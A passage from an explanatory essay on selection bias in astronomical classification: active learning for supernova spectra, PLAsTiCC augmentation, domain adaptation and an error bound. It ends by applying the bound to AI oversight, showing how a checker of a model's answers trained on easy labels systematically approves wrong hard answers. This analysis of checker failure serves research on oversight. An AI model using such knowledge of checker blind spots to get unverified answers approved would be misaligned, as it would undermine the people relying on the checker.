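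Astronomers usually observe several objects in a night, so they need a batch of targets. The ten stars with the highest scores may be nearly identical, in which case labeling all ten adds little more than labeling one. Richards and colleagues tried drawing stars at random, with probability proportional to their scores. *Optimizing spectroscopic follow-up strategies for supernova photometric classification with active learning* (Ishida, Beck and colleagues, 2018) uses provisional labels instead. Its method picks the most uncertain supernova, assigns it a type at random according to the forest's probabilities, retrains as if that type were correct, and picks the next one. This makes near-copies of the first supernova less likely to enter the same batch. The method worked best with batches of five supernovae.

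### A controlled test on variable stars

To compare the remedies, Richards and colleagues divided the 1,542 stars with known classes into two halves of 771. They selected the labelled half so that stars with short periods and small amplitudes were scarce, and hid the classes of the other half. Without any correction, the median error rate on the hidden half was 29.1%. Cross-validation on all 1,542 stars gave an error rate of 21.8%, although part of the difference must come from having more stars to train on.

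Active learning then received 100 labels, in ten rounds of ten. The table gives mean error rates, for which the uncorrected figure is 28.9%.

| Method | Error rate |
|---|---|
| No correction | 28.9% |
| Weighting by class | 28.5% |
| Self-training | 29.6% |
| Co-training, two versions | 29.4% and 30.0% |
| 100 random labels | 28.0% |
| 100 labels, first rule, highest scores | 25.5% |
| 100 labels, first rule, random draw by score | 27.3% |
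| 100 labels, second rule, highest scores | 25.5% |
| 100 labels, second rule, random draw by score | 25.9% |

Self-training adds the classifier's most confident predictions to the labelled sample as if they were true labels. Co-training does the same with two classifiers that use different features and label stars for each other. Neither requires new work from people, but both raised the error rate. The most confident predictions are for stars close to the labelled ones, so the common classes gradually spread into regions where they do not belong. Neither method can add a class that is missing from the labelled sample. The damage was worst in some of the scarce classes, such as W Ursae Majoris, which had only 16 labelled stars. Its error rate rose from 41% to 51% with self-training and about 61% with co-training, but fell to between 19% and 27% with new labels for chosen stars.

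Weighting gained only 0.4 percentage points, or about three stars, but this was a weak test of it. The team's random forest software accepted weights for classes but not for individual stars, so they weighted each class by its share of the targets divided by its share of the labelled sample. This corrects for label shift, but they had created the bias by selecting on period and amplitude, so the weights should have depended on those features. They also computed the class weights from the true classes of the target stars, which a real survey would not know.

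The gain from active learning also needs caution, because some of the 3.4 points may well come from an easier test. Richards and colleagues left the 100 newly labelled stars out of the final error rate, so that the classifier got no credit for answers it had been given. But the selection rules favour stars in regions where the classifier does badly, so the remaining stars are easier to classify. The uncorrected forest made about 223 mistakes on 771 stars, and an error rate of 25.5% on the remaining 671 is about 171 mistakes. If 52 of the 100 chosen stars were among the original mistakes, removing them would alone explain the whole improvement, but the true number is unknown. The result for 100 random labels does not have this problem, because removing random stars leaves the test about as hard as before.

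### Stars that belonged to no existing class

The ASAS survey is better evidence because the new labels covered only a tiny fraction of its stars. Richards and colleagues ran nine rounds with the second rule, drawing about 50 stars in each. Eleven people looked at 615 stars, 1.2% of the survey, using a website that showed the light curves and linked to other astronomical catalogues. A star entered the labelled sample only if at least 70% of the people who looked at it gave it a class, and the team ignored the votes of people who disagreed with the majority too often. The team accepted 415 stars.

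An existing catalogue gave confident classes for about 12,000 of the stars, and the forest's agreement with those classes rose from 65.5% to 79.5%. Even if all 415 accepted stars had been in this group, they would make up only 3.5% of it, too few to account for a 14-point rise. The share of all ASAS stars that the forest classified with a probability above 0.5 rose from 14.6% to 42.9%, and the number of supposed double-mode RR Lyrae stars fell from 9,109 to 442.

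Agreement with a catalogue is an imperfect measure because the catalogue contains mistakes. Even a forest the team trained on the catalogue's labels matched the held-out labels only 90% of the time. Some of the new classifier's remaining disagreement with the catalogue arose because it used finer classes.

The labelled sample had been missing whole classes. One participant noticed that many of the selected red giants had small amplitudes and periods of 10 to 75 days, unlike any class on the list. The team found two classes of small-amplitude red giants in the literature and also added a class of red giants with long secondary periods. They labelled 98 stars in these three classes, and the retrained forest assigned 18,411 stars to them, 37% of the survey. The original forest could not have classified any true member of these classes correctly, however the team had weighted its training data,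 because the classes were not among its possible outputs.

### More labels of the usual kind

Ishida and colleagues applied uncertainty sampling to the corrected release of the 2010 supernova challenge. They started with 1,094 labelled supernovae and compared three ways of choosing 1,000 more to label, one at a time. The first imitated astronomers' normal practice by finding the closest unlabelled match to each supernova in the original labelled sample and choosing from those matches. The second chose at random, and the third chose the supernova whose probability of being type Ia was closest to 0.5. The team measured performance on a separate fifth of the unlabelled supernovae, from which the classifier never selected any, so this test avoids the problem with the variable stars.

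Adding a thousand labels of the usual kind changed almost nothing. The classifier still found 92% of the type Ia supernovae, but only 36% of the objects it called Ia were Ia, and the figure of merit stayed at 0.15. Random labels raised the figure of merit to 0.32, and chosen labels raised it to 0.39. With chosen labels, the classifier found fewer of the type Ia supernovae (73%), but 78% of the objects it called Ia were Ia, a trade-off that suits cosmologists.

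Random selection did worse because it used some of its labels on bright supernovae, which the original sample already covered. After 900 labels, the randomly selected supernovae looked much like the targets, but the full training sample still included the original bright ones. The supernovae selected where the classifier was weakest were mostly faint from the start, which offset the original sample's bias toward bright ones.

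### How the selection bias returns

The 0.39 depends on labels that nobody could obtain. Ishida and colleagues let the classifier request a spectrum of any supernova, however faint, after its complete light curve was known, by which time the supernova would have disappeared.

They therefore repeated the test night by night over a simulated 180-day survey. The classifier used only the measurements made so far, and could select only supernovae with an r magnitude of 24 or brighter that night, which they assumed was the limit for an 8-metre telescope. With one spectrum a night, the figure of merit was 0.23 and the purity 55%. Random selection under the same limit gave 0.18 and 45%.

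The brightness limit does not explain the whole drop in the figure of merit from 0.39 to 0.23. The classifier also received about 160 new labels instead of 1,000, used incomplete light curves, and had a different set of targets. With five spectra a night and the same starting sample, the figure of merit recovered to 0.31 and the purity to 69%.

The effect of the limit is clearer in the sample that the classifier collected. In another version of the test, the classifier started with only five labelled supernovae and chose five more each night. It ended with 810, of which 48% were type Ia, compared with 51% of the original labelled sample and less than a quarter of the targets. The chosen supernovae were only slightly fainter than those in the original sample. Active learning changed which of the brighter supernovae astronomers observed, but no query rule can obtain a spectrum for a supernova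 that never becomes brighter than magnitude 24, so e(x) is zero there and overlap still fails.

Although still not representative, this sample was much more useful than the original. The classifier trained on it had a purity of 76% and a figure of merit of 0.22, compared with 36% and 0.15 for the usual sample with complete light curves. The new sample had 26% fewer objects and, by the team's estimate, needed almost exactly the same exposure time on the telescope.

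In the variable-star survey, a similar bias came from the labellers. Some light curves are too noisy or irregular for anyone to classify. To avoid wasting time on them, Richards and colleagues multiplied each star's score by 1 − C, where C is the estimated probability that people would fail to classify it. A star with a score of 100 and a 95% chance of failure drops to 5, while a star with a score of 10 and a 20% chance drops only to 8. People are therefore more likely to see the second star, although a label for the first would be worth ten times as much.

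The team estimated C from the first round's results, using how clearly periodic each star was. They acknowledge that this steers the selection away from stars without a regular period, such as the young stars called T Tauri. The rule for accepting labels had a similar effect, since it discarded 200 of the 615 stars that people had studied. Both decisions were reasonable given the limited time, but they made easy stars more likely to end up with labels, which is how the original bias arose. If people also fail to label one class more often than another with similar features, the missing labels violate the covariate shift assumption too.

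### Paying for labels in telescope time

A faint supernova takes more telescope time to label than a bright one, so counting labels can understate the time active learning needs. *Active learning with RESSPECT* (Kennamer, Ishida and colleagues, 2020) tested a system that budgets telescope time instead. The RESSPECT project aims to recommend which objects from the Rubin Observatory's survey should get a spectrum. In the simulation, the system had six hours a night on a 4-metre telescope and six on an 8-metre one, with at most two hours for any object. The time each supernova needed changed from night to night with its brightness, which the system often had to estimate from an unfinished light curve.

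The classifier was a committee of ten random forests, so a selection rule could use the disagreement among the forests as well as their average prediction. Suppose all ten forests give one supernova a probability of 0.5 of being type Ia, while for another, five give 0.9 and five give 0.1. Both average 0.5, so uncertainty sampling ranks them equally. But all the forests rate the first light curve as ambiguous, while their predictions for the second conflict, so a label for the second could show which forests are right. One of the three rules measured this disagreement. Another chose the supernovae with the most uncertain average, and the third chose the batch whose types were most uncertain when taken together, which discourages selecting near-copies.

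The team ran each rule for 160 nights, once from the full biased sample of 1,103 supernovae and once from only ten of them. Each run added about 1,800 labels. These are the final figures of merit:

| Selection rule | Starting from 1,103 labels | Starting from 10 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Most uncertain individually | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Greatest disagreement, as a batch | 0.34 | 0.31 |
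| Most uncertain as a batch | 0.32 | 0.34 |

The best rule beat random selection by 0.04 from the large starting sample and by 0.07 from the small one. These gains are modest, and the ranking of the three rules is uncertain. Only about 230 of the 1,000 supernovae in the test set would be type Ia, so chance puts an uncertainty of about 0.03 on the efficiency. The more complicated batch methods had no clear advantage over taking the most uncertain objects, and adjusting the scores for the telescope time each spectrum needs made almost no difference.

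Comparing the two columns shows that starting with 1,093 extra spectra of the usual bright kind raised the best result only from 0.34 to 0.35. A run that began with 1,000 randomly selected supernovae, and then added more at random, reached 0.37. Kennamer and colleagues conclude that a new survey should plan its labelled sample from the first night, before a bias builds up. Their simulation assumed that every requested spectrum gave a correct label, and it left out the weather.

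### Active learning on a live survey

The first real-time trial showed how much those omissions matter. *Real-Time Active Learning for optimised spectroscopic follow-up* (Möller, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) used Fink, one of several brokers, services that receive a survey's alerts about changing objects and sort them within minutes. The alerts came from an existing survey, the Zwicky Transient Facility, which sent about 200,000 a night. The classifier had to recognise type Ia supernovae early, usually about nine days after their first detection. Each night, a program sent astronomers the ten objects to which the classifier gave probabilities closest to 0.5, and they observed some of these with a 2.3-metre telescope in Australia.

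Between September 2023 and August 2024, the system produced 178 candidates for follow-up. The telescope supplied labels for 68 of them, and public reports and catalogues supplied labels for another 42. The remaining 68 never received a label. For most of these, bad weather or more urgent targets delayed the observation until the object had faded, and a few had spectra too weak to classify. The unlabelled candidates were mostly faint.

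The classifier began with 30 labelled light curves. Adding 92 chosen spectra improved it as much as adding at least 127 of the spectra that astronomers had reported publicly over the same period. The chosen objects included some that supernova training sets usually lack, such as microlensing events, in which the gravity of a passing object briefly makes a star behind it look brighter. The team estimates that this approach would save about 1.5 of 5.3 nights of telescope time if every observation succeeded. In practice, they had to schedule about twice the time that the successful spectra needed.

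This trial cannot show whether the classifier improved on objects that no one would normally label. All 2,340 supernovae in the test set already had a recorded type, and 68% of them were type Ia, partly because of how astronomers choose what to observe.

### What the Rubin Observatory's survey will get

The Rubin Observatory officially began its ten-year survey on 30 June 2026 (Astronomy, *Vera C. Rubin Observatory begins its Legacy Survey of Space and Time*, 2026). The survey will produce millions of alerts a night, and seven brokers, including Fink, are to receive the full stream. Follow-up had started on a small scale during preparations, when one of the observatory's alerts led to the detection of four supernovae (Williams, *Rubin Alert Leads to First Follow-Up Observations and Detection of Four Supernovae*, 2026).

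Most of the spectra will come from 4MOST, an instrument on a 4-metre telescope in Chile that takes 2,436 spectra at once through optical fibres. It began its five-year programme in November 2026, according to LMU Munich's *Cosmology* (2026). The roughly 10,000 type Ia spectra that astronomers expect will come from one of its 25 surveys, the Time Domain Extragalactic Survey (TiDES). *TiDES* (Frohmaier, Vincenzi and colleagues, 2025) describes plans to observe more than 30,000 supernovae and other short-lived objects while they are still visible.

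TiDES will not use active learning. The telescope serves many surveys at once, so TiDES cannot point it at an interesting supernova. But wherever the telescope points, there should be enough fibres for every suitable object in view. TiDES plans to accept any object that Rubin has detected in at least three filters and on at least two nights, provided its magnitude is 22.5 or brighter. It will drop an object after four days unless a new measurement shows it is still bright enough.

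Under this rule, selection depends mainly on measured brightness and where the telescope happens to point, so astronomers can calculate the chance that a given object got a spectrum. That makes the covariate shift assumption much more plausible than it was for earlier samples, whose observers favoured objects that looked like type Ia. If the chance is known, it can also replace the estimated propensity score used in weighting and stratifying.

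The rule doesn't cover objects fainter than magnitude 22.5. That limit is 1.5 magnitudes brighter than the one Ishida and colleagues simulated, so an object must be about four times as bright to qualify. Rubin also covers far more sky each night than 4MOST can, and Frohmaier and colleagues expect spectra for only a small fraction of its live objects. Active learning could direct other telescopes to some of the rest. The Fink team is building a network that would automatically pass its selections to robotic telescopes, although these also have difficulty observing faint targets.

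TiDES will take spectra of more than 200,000 galaxies whose supernovae were too faint or have already faded. A galaxy does not fade, so astronomers can observe it years later and combine several exposures. Its spectrum gives the supernova's redshift, which helps a classifier interpret the light curve, but the supernova's type remains a prediction. De Jong and Walcher (2026) report in *4MOST Facility Overview* that the first 4MOST data release is due in early 2027.

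## Making the training data resemble the unlabelled cases

TiDES will label almost no supernovae fainter than magnitude 22.5, so astronomers also want to make better use of the bright ones. One way is to alter a bright supernova's light curve to look like a faint one's and keep the label. Another is to train a classifier to represent bright and faint supernovae in the same way internally, so that what it learns from the bright ones applies to the faint ones.

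### Moving a supernova further away

Kyle Boone, then a graduate student at Berkeley, used the first approach to win PLAsTiCC, the later contest that Allam and colleagues describe. The organisers simulated three years of the Rubin Observatory's survey. The 1,094 teams that entered in the autumn of 2018 had labels for 7,846 objects and had to classify another 3,492,888, including variable stars, stellar flares and active galaxies as well as supernovae. The median redshift was 0.18 for the labelled objects and 0.43 for the whole data set.

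*Avocado* (Boone, 2019) begins by fitting a Gaussian process to each labelled light curve. STACCATO fitted a separate curve in each filter, but Boone fitted a single surface that gives the brightness at every time and wavelength, so a measurement in one filter helps to estimate the brightness in the others. Boone could also use the surface to change the redshift, by reading off the brightness at the shorter wavelengths that the new redshift would move into each filter.

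Making a labelled supernova at redshift 0.18 resemble one at redshift 0.77 requires stretching both its wavelengths and its duration by a factor of 1.77/1.18 = 1.5.

1. Stretch the observation dates by 1.5, and read the surface at wavelengths 1.5 times shorter than those of the filters. For the i filter, at about 750 nanometres, this means reading it at about 500 nanometres, close to the g filter.
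2. Dim the light curve to allow for the greater distance, in this case by a factor of about 30.
3. Delete a block of 250 days, to imitate the part of the year when the object is not visible at night, and then delete more observations at random until the light curve is as sparse as those of the target cases.
4. Add noise typical of the target cases, together with the uncertainty of the surface itself.
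5. Replace the exact redshift with a rough estimate, by copying the error in the estimate for some other object whose exact redshift is known.
6. Keep the new light curve only if the survey would have detected the object at least twice.

Boone generated up to 100 versions of each labelled object, 591,410 in total, and trained boosted decision trees on 41 features of each version. The procedure uses the dates, noise and estimated redshifts of the target cases, but none of their labels.

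This supernova can move to a redshift of 0.77 at most. Boone allowed wavelengths to increase by at most 50% and redshift by at most a factor of five, so a supernova at redshift 0.05 can move only to 0.25, while one at 0.4 can move to 1.1. Beyond these limits, the method would have to extrapolate to ultraviolet light that no filter recorded. The version that won the contest had no such limits, and its light curves left out the uncertainty of the surface. Correcting these two faults was the main reason Boone's score later improved from 0.680 to 0.649 (lower is better), so unrealistic copies can evidently do harm.

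### How much the copies contributed

The contest score was a logarithmic loss, the average of −ln(p) over the objects, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. Classes had equal weight in the average however common they were, except for a few that counted double. A classifier that always gave the correct class a probability of 0.5 would score 0.69. *Results of the Photometric LSST Astronomical Time-series Classification Challenge (PLAsTiCC)* (Hložek, Ponder and colleagues, 2020) lists scores of 0.685, 0.699 and 0.700 for the top three entries, on the two thirds of the data that determined the ranking. Boone's figure of 0.680 matches the average over all the data.

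Boone's improved classifier had an AUC of 0.957 for type Ia supernovae, compared with 0.934 for the best single classifier from another team. It is hard to say how much of this lead came from the altered light curves. The teams in second and third place also degraded their training data, while Hložek and colleagues list no such step for the fourth-placed entry, which had a competition score of 0.704. Boone was also the only astronomer among the top three finishers, and chose features that help to separate types of supernova.

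It is also hard to decide how many copies to make at each redshift. Matching the target cases requires knowing how common each type is at each distance, and even the best measurements of supernova rates beyond redshift 1 are uncertain by about 50%. Boone avoided this problem by spreading the copies over the allowed redshifts and then weighting them so that every class had the same redshift distribution. The classifier therefore could not learn from how common a type was at a given redshift.

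Without those weights, the classifier relied heavily on redshift. In the main part of the survey, with its purity set at 95%, it found 80% of the type Ia supernovae at redshift 0.8, where nearly 70% of the detected objects are type Ia. It found fewer than 40% at low redshifts, where they make up a smaller share. The weighted classifier found about 70% at low redshifts, and this percentage fell steadily with distance as the data became noisier. Boone then removed many of either the nearby or the distant type Ia supernovae from the training set. At the lowest and highest redshifts, the percentage found by the unweighted classifier differed by more than a factor of two depending on which were missing, while the weighted classifier's barely changed. The weights lowered the overall AUC only from 0.957 to 0.952.

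### What degrading cannot add

The contest also tested what happens when the targets include kinds of object that nobody has labelled. The organisers put 13,087 objects of four such kinds among the targets, about 0.4% of the total, and asked for the probability that each target belonged to an unspecified "Other" class. The four kinds included calcium-rich transients and pair-instability supernovae, which are explosions of extremely massive stars. Dimming a familiar supernova or adding noise to its data cannot turn it into an example of these kinds.

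The leading teams did not really detect them. For an object outside our galaxy, Boone estimated the probability of "Other" as

P(type II) + 0.6 P(type Ibc) + 0.2 P(type Iax) + 0.2 P(superluminous)

and then rescaled all the probabilities to add up to 1. The formula treats an object as more likely to be new if it resembles certain known supernovae, which worked because three of the four hidden kinds did. Boone found the coefficients by submitting entries and watching the public score, which the organisers calculated from the true classes of a third of the targets. All the top five teams used similar formulas, and Boone knows of no entry that succeeded in identifying new objects. A real survey has no public score to tune against. The formulas also affected the result: without the "Other" objects, the first and second places would have been reversed.

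The same limitation applies within a known type. Type Iax supernovae are peculiar relatives of type Ia, and the labelled sample had 183 of them and 2,313 ordinary type Ia. The classifier mistook 27% of the type Iax targets for type Ia, but 3% of type Ia for Iax. Boone suggests that the 183 did not cover the class's full variety. If so, copying them would repeat the same gaps.

Distant supernovae may also differ from nearby ones in ways that distance does not explain. The properties of a type Ia supernova are related to the mass of its galaxy, and galaxies have changed over the history of the universe. A set of nearby supernovae altered to look as if they were at high redshift would then contain the wrong mixture of subtypes. Boone's weighting could help if astronomers measured the relevant property for every labelled object, but not if a subtype existed only at high redshift and had no labelled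 examples.

Like the 2010 challenge, PLAsTiCC was a lenient test in this respect, because it simulated distant and nearby supernovae with the same models. But in *Photometric Data-driven Classification of Type Ia Supernovae in the Open Supernova Catalog* (2020), Dobryakov, Malanchev and colleagues found that classifiers trained on the PLAsTiCC simulations did significantly worse on real supernovae, and vice versa.

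Degrading is therefore most reliable for differences whose cause is well understood, such as distance, noise and missing observations. (In AI oversight, the nearest equivalent is to construct hard tasks around answers that are known in advance.)

### A labelled sample with a sharp limit

In *Optimising a magnitude-limited spectroscopic training sample for photometric classification of supernovae*, Carrick, Hook and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of the copies directly. They simulated the TiDES selection on the corrected release of the 2010 challenge. The chance of a usable spectrum was 50% at magnitude 22.25 and zero beyond 22.75. They trained on half of the eligible supernovae, about 500, and left the rest in the test set so that it still included bright objects. They repeated this with ten different samples.

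They also simulated 1,000 hours on the Very Large Telescope, which has 8-metre mirrors, and 100 hours on the Extremely Large Telescope, which is still under construction. This added about 1,000 faint supernovae. Finally, they used Boone's software to create up to 50 altered copies of each labelled supernova. The table shows the mean AUC for four kinds of classifier.

| Training sample | Size | Nearest neighbours | Support vector machine | Neural network | Boosted trees |
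|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright only | about 500 | 0.547 | 0.671 | 0.702 | 0.628 |
| Bright, with copies | up to 25,000 | 0.955 | 0.942 | 0.965 | 0.955 |
| Bright and faint | about 1,500 | 0.961 | 0.960 | 0.946 | 0.969 |
| Bright and faint, with copies | up to 75,000 | 0.985 | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.984 |
| Random sample | 1,103 | 0.964 | 0.963 | 0.934 | 0.966 |

The classifiers did little better than chance when trained only on bright supernovae. StratLearn's uncorrected random forest had an AUC of 0.902 on the same release, but it used different features and twice as many labels, and its labelled sample included some fainter objects.

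Copies of the bright supernovae raised the AUC almost as much as 1,000 real faint ones, and they cost only computing time. The real ones were still better where purity mattered. Carrick and colleagues wanted a sample of type Ia supernovae that was 95% pure. With copies of the bright supernovae, boosted trees could reach this in only one run out of ten, but with real faint supernovae they reached it in all ten. (Reaching 95% says nothing about how many supernovae the classifier finds. Trees trained on the bright sample alone managed it in seven runs, but found very few.)

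The best results came from combining real faint supernovae with copies. This qualifies Boone's advice to spend telescope time on well-observed supernovae at intermediate redshifts and simulate the distant ones. Carrick and colleagues, whose team included Boone, suggest that including real faint supernovae reduces how far the procedure has to extrapolate. Copying only the bright ones left some parts of the target population uncovered, probably because of Boone's limits on redshift.

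Like the labelled sample in the 2010 challenge, the bright sample contained too many type Ia supernovae. Carrick and colleagues changed the sample to match the share of type Ia among the targets, but the classifiers did no better. This is expected because the AUC depends only on how objects are ranked, and correcting for a different share of type Ia multiplies every object's odds by the same factor, which doesn't change the ranking. The bright sample failed because it lacked the features of faint supernovae. Matching the shares in the sample of bright supernovae and copies raised the AUC by about 0.01, though the test had only three runs. It made almost no difference once the sample included real faint supernovae.

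The copies depend on an assumed formula relating redshift to distance, which the software uses to calculate how much to dim a supernova. Cosmologists want to measure that same relation with type Ia supernovae. Boone found that the choice of formula had little effect on the classifications, but Carrick and colleagues still recommend testing whether it affects the final cosmological results.

### Shifting one galaxy's stars onto another's

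Domain adaptation methods use unlabelled target data to make a model trained on one distribution work on another. Most of the examples here align the two sets of data so that labelled and target cases of the same class end up in the same place.

Cepheids, pulsating stars whose period is closely related to their luminosity, provide a simple example. Some pulsate in the fundamental mode and others in the first overtone, and overtone stars are brighter than fundamental ones at the same period. On a plot of magnitude against period for one galaxy, the two kinds form two bands, and a classifier can learn a line that separates them. Suppose it learns the line from stars in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbour of our galaxy. The galaxy M33 is about 17 times as far away, so similar stars there appear about six magnitudes fainter, and the line is in the wrong place for them.

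Vilalta, Gupta and Macri (2014), in *Domain Adaptation under Data Misalignment*, shift one set of stars to line up with the other. A related paper, Gupta's *Adapting predictive models for Cepheid variable star classification using linear regression*, describes the Cepheids in each mode as a straight line with random scatter, then looks for the shift that makes the observed stars in the second galaxy most probable. This needs no labels from the second galaxy.

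Importance weights could not solve this problem because they are valid only if the same input has the same label probabilities in both galaxies. Here, a star with a given period and apparent magnitude may be a fundamental pulsator in one galaxy and an overtone pulsator in the other. Alignment works because the difference has a single known cause, distance, which changes every star's magnitude by the same amount.

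Even here, the match can be imperfect. As Vilalta (2018) points out in *Transfer Learning in Astronomy*, the less luminous stars in a distant galaxy fall below the detection limit. Shifting the stars until the average magnitudes agreed would therefore match the luminous stars that were detected with typical ones from the nearer galaxy. Benavente, Protopapas and Pichara (2018), in *Automatic Survey-Invariant Classification of Variable Stars*, allow for more complicated differences between surveys by describing the stars in each survey as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters and shifting, rotating and rescaling each cluster separately.

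### Removing the difference inside a neural network

For images or whole light curves, nobody can say in advance which shift is needed, but a neural network can learn one. Its early layers turn each input x into a list of numbers, its representation, and its last layers predict the class from that list. Domain adaptation trains the early layers to give labelled and target cases similar representations. There are two common ways to do this.

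Discrepancy matching adds a penalty for any difference between the two sets of representations. The usual measure is the maximum mean discrepancy. Let k(a, b) be a score for how similar two representations are. Then

discrepancy² = average k within the labelled sample + average k within the targets − 2 × average k between the two

If the average similarity score is 0.6 within each set and 0.2 between the sets, the squared discrepancy is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.8. If the score between the sets rises to 0.6, the discrepancy is zero. For suitable similarity scores, this happens only when the two distributions are identical. Training minimises the network's classification error on the labelled sample plus a multiple of the discrepancy.

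Domain-adversarial training uses a second classifier to predict from the representation whether a case is labelled or unlabelled. This is the same task as estimating a propensity score, but weighting uses the information that separates the two sets, while adversarial training adjusts the early layers to remove it. Each step updates the second classifier to improve its predictions, and updates the early layers to make those predictions worse while still allowing the last layers to predict the class. Ideally, the second classifier ends up doing no better than chance.

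Ćiprijanović, Jenkins and colleagues (2020), in *Domain adaptation techniques for improved cross-domain study of galaxy mergers*, tried both methods on a network that had to recognise merging galaxies in simulated images of distant galaxies. The labelled and target images differed only in that one set included observational noise, and both methods greatly improved performance on the targets. According to *DeepMerge II* (2021), an earlier classifier was right on 79% of images of the kind it had learned from but about 50% of the other kind, which is no better than guessing.

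Results on supernovae are less consistent. *Automated Supernova Ia Classification Using Adaptive Learning Techniques* (Gupta, Pampana and colleagues, 2016) compared kernel mean matching with subspace alignment. According to Vilalta's summary, kernel mean matching, which weights the labelled cases to make the discrepancy small, improved accuracy with most classifiers. Subspace alignment finds the main directions in which each data set varies and maps one set of directions onto the other. It reduced accuracy, which Vilalta attributes to the two data sets still not overlapping enough afterwards.

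Vilalta, Gupta and colleagues (2018) made a wider comparison in *A General Approach to Domain Adaptation with Applications in Astronomy*. They used 718 labelled and 11,946 unlabelled supernovae from the 2010 challenge and, for contrast, classified landforms in one region of Mars using labels from another.

| Method | Supernovae, accuracy | Mars landforms, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 69.1% | 74.4% |
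| Subspace alignment | 62.6% | 85.2% |
| Joint distribution adaptation | 70.6% | 80.4% |
| Optimal transport, support vector machine | 77.6% | 85.2% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 80.4% | 88.6% |
| Neural network with 100 chosen target labels | 85.8% | 80.4% |

All eight versions of adaptation in the comparison helped on the Mars data, but only three helped on the supernovae. The other five did slightly or considerably worse than no adaptation. If the targets had the same mix of types as the challenge as a whole, labelling every one "not type Ia" would be right about 75% of the time, and only two of the eight versions would beat that.

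On the supernovae, adding labels for 100 targets chosen by active learning helped more than any alignment method. The classifier was tested on a separate half of the targets, but active learning could again select objects that no telescope could label. The choice of model also mattered, since a support vector machine given the same number of labels reached only 69.3%.

### An error bound with a term nobody can measure

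Shai Ben-David and colleagues, in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010), proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do on target cases. For every classifier h in a given family,

target error of h ≤ labelled error of h + D + λ

The labelled error is the error rate on the distribution that produced the labelled sample. D measures how much the labelled and target distributions differ, as measured by this family of classifiers. Any two classifiers in the family disagree at some rate on labelled cases and at some rate on target cases, and D is the largest difference between those two rates across all pairs. λ is the smallest sum of labelled and target error that a single classifier in the family can achieve.

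The proof is short. Let g be the classifier that achieves λ.

1. When h is wrong about a target case, either g is wrong too or the two disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of g plus the rate at which h and g disagree on targets.
2. By the definition of D, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement on labelled cases plus D.
3. When h and g disagree on a labelled case, at least one of them is wrong. So their rate of disagreement there is at most the labelled error of h plus the labelled error of g.

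Adding these up gives the bound, because the two errors of g add up to λ.

The labelled sample gives an estimate of the first term. Unlabelled data are enough to estimate D, because one can see whether two classifiers disagree without knowing which is right. But estimating λ requires target labels, because it depends on a classifier's errors on target cases. In the Cepheid example, λ is large before the shift because no single line separates the two kinds of star in both galaxies.

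Alignment makes D smaller, but this does not guarantee a lower target error, because the bound then applies to classifiers that see only the new representation, and λ may be larger for them. Suppose a network gives every supernova the same representation. D is then zero, but the classifier has to give every object the same answer. With the type Ia shares of the corrected 2010 release (51% of the labelled supernovae and 23% of the targets), answering "not Ia" every time gives errors of 0.51 and 0.23, so λ is 0.74 and the bound is of little use. A well-trained network will not discard all the information, since it also has to classify the labelled sample, but λ still cannot be zero if D is zero and the class shares differ between the two samples.

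### When perfect alignment guarantees mistakes

Suppose the labelled and target representations have exactly the same distribution. Any classifier that uses them must then call the same share of both sets type Ia. Let this share be q. If 51% of the labelled supernovae are type Ia, at least |q − 0.51| of the predictions there must be wrong, because each mistake can change the predicted share by only one object. The same applies to the targets, so

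labelled error ≥ |q − 0.51|

target error ≥ |q − 0.23|

labelled error + target error ≥ 0.51 − 0.23 = 0.28

A network that aligned the two sets perfectly and made no mistakes on the labelled sample would still misclassify at least 28% of the targets, while a program that never classified anything as type Ia would misclassify only 23%.

The argument requires only that the shares differ, whatever the cause. In PLAsTiCC they differed in the other direction, with type Ia making up 29% of the labelled objects and 48% of the targets, so the two errors would add up to at least 0.18. The minimum is lower if alignment is incomplete. With shares of 51% and 23%, the errors add up to at least 0.28 − δ if the share of objects classified as type Ia can differ by up to δ between the two sets. In the comparison by Vilalta and colleagues, domain-adversarial training had a target error of 19.6%. If their supernovae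 had those same shares, then either the alignment was incomplete or the network misclassified at least 8.4% of the labelled distribution.

The galaxy images that Ćiprijanović and colleagues used did not have this problem. Adding noise to an image does not change whether the galaxy is merging, so the share of mergers was the same in both sets and the argument implies no minimum error. Among supernovae, however, faintness is evidence that an object is not type Ia. A network that removes all trace of the difference between the labelled and target cases also removes that evidence. Training on Boone's copies does not require removing it, because the copies keep their new redshift and brightness as features.

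Weighting the labelled classes to match their shares among the targets removes the 0.28, but this requires knowing the target shares. Even then, alignment may match the wrong classes. If both sets were half type Ia, a network could represent faint type Ia supernovae as it does bright ones of other types, and faint ones of other types as it does bright type Ia supernovae. The two distributions would be identical and the labelled error could be zero, but every prediction on the targets would be wrong.

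The same calculation applies to a program that checks a model's answers. Suppose the model is right on 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones. A developer trains the checker on answers to easy questions that experts have verified, and aligns its representations of answers to easy and hard questions. If the alignment is perfect, the checker must approve the same share of both, and its error rates on the two sets add up to at least 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40.

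If the checker makes no mistakes on easy answers, it approves 90% of the hard ones, although only 50% are right. So at least 40% of all hard answers are wrong but approved, which is at least 44% of the approved answers. Weighting the easy answers so that correct ones make up half the total weight would remove this minimum, but the developer would first have to know how often the model is right on hard questions.

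## Trusting a capable model to generalise from easy labels

Almost everything a supernova classifier has learned comes from its training sample, so the remedies described so far all change that sample or the way the classifier uses it. A large language model has learned far more before it is trained on any labels, because pretraining teaches it to predict the next word in an enormous body of text that includes textbooks, solved problems and arguments about hard questions. Some researchers think such a model already represents the answers to many hard questions, or at least the difference between a right answer and a wrong one. If so, a few easy labels need only show which task the developer means, and the model applies what it learned in pretraining to the hard cases as well.

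On this view, correcting for covariate shift may be unnecessary, because a model that can already tell correct answers from incorrect ones at every level of difficulty can fit the easy cases without doing worse on the hard ones. In terms of Ben-David's bound, λ would be small without any alignment. Researchers test the view on questions whose answers they know but withhold from the model.

A more recent version of the view relies on much more training. Some people expect that rewarding models for success on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will also make them good at tasks nobody can check. Bowkis and colleagues report this expectation but doubt it. Models have become good at writing, which has no answer key, but this does not show that skill carries over to tasks people cannot judge, because people can judge writing reliably.

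### Easy questions for a hard exam

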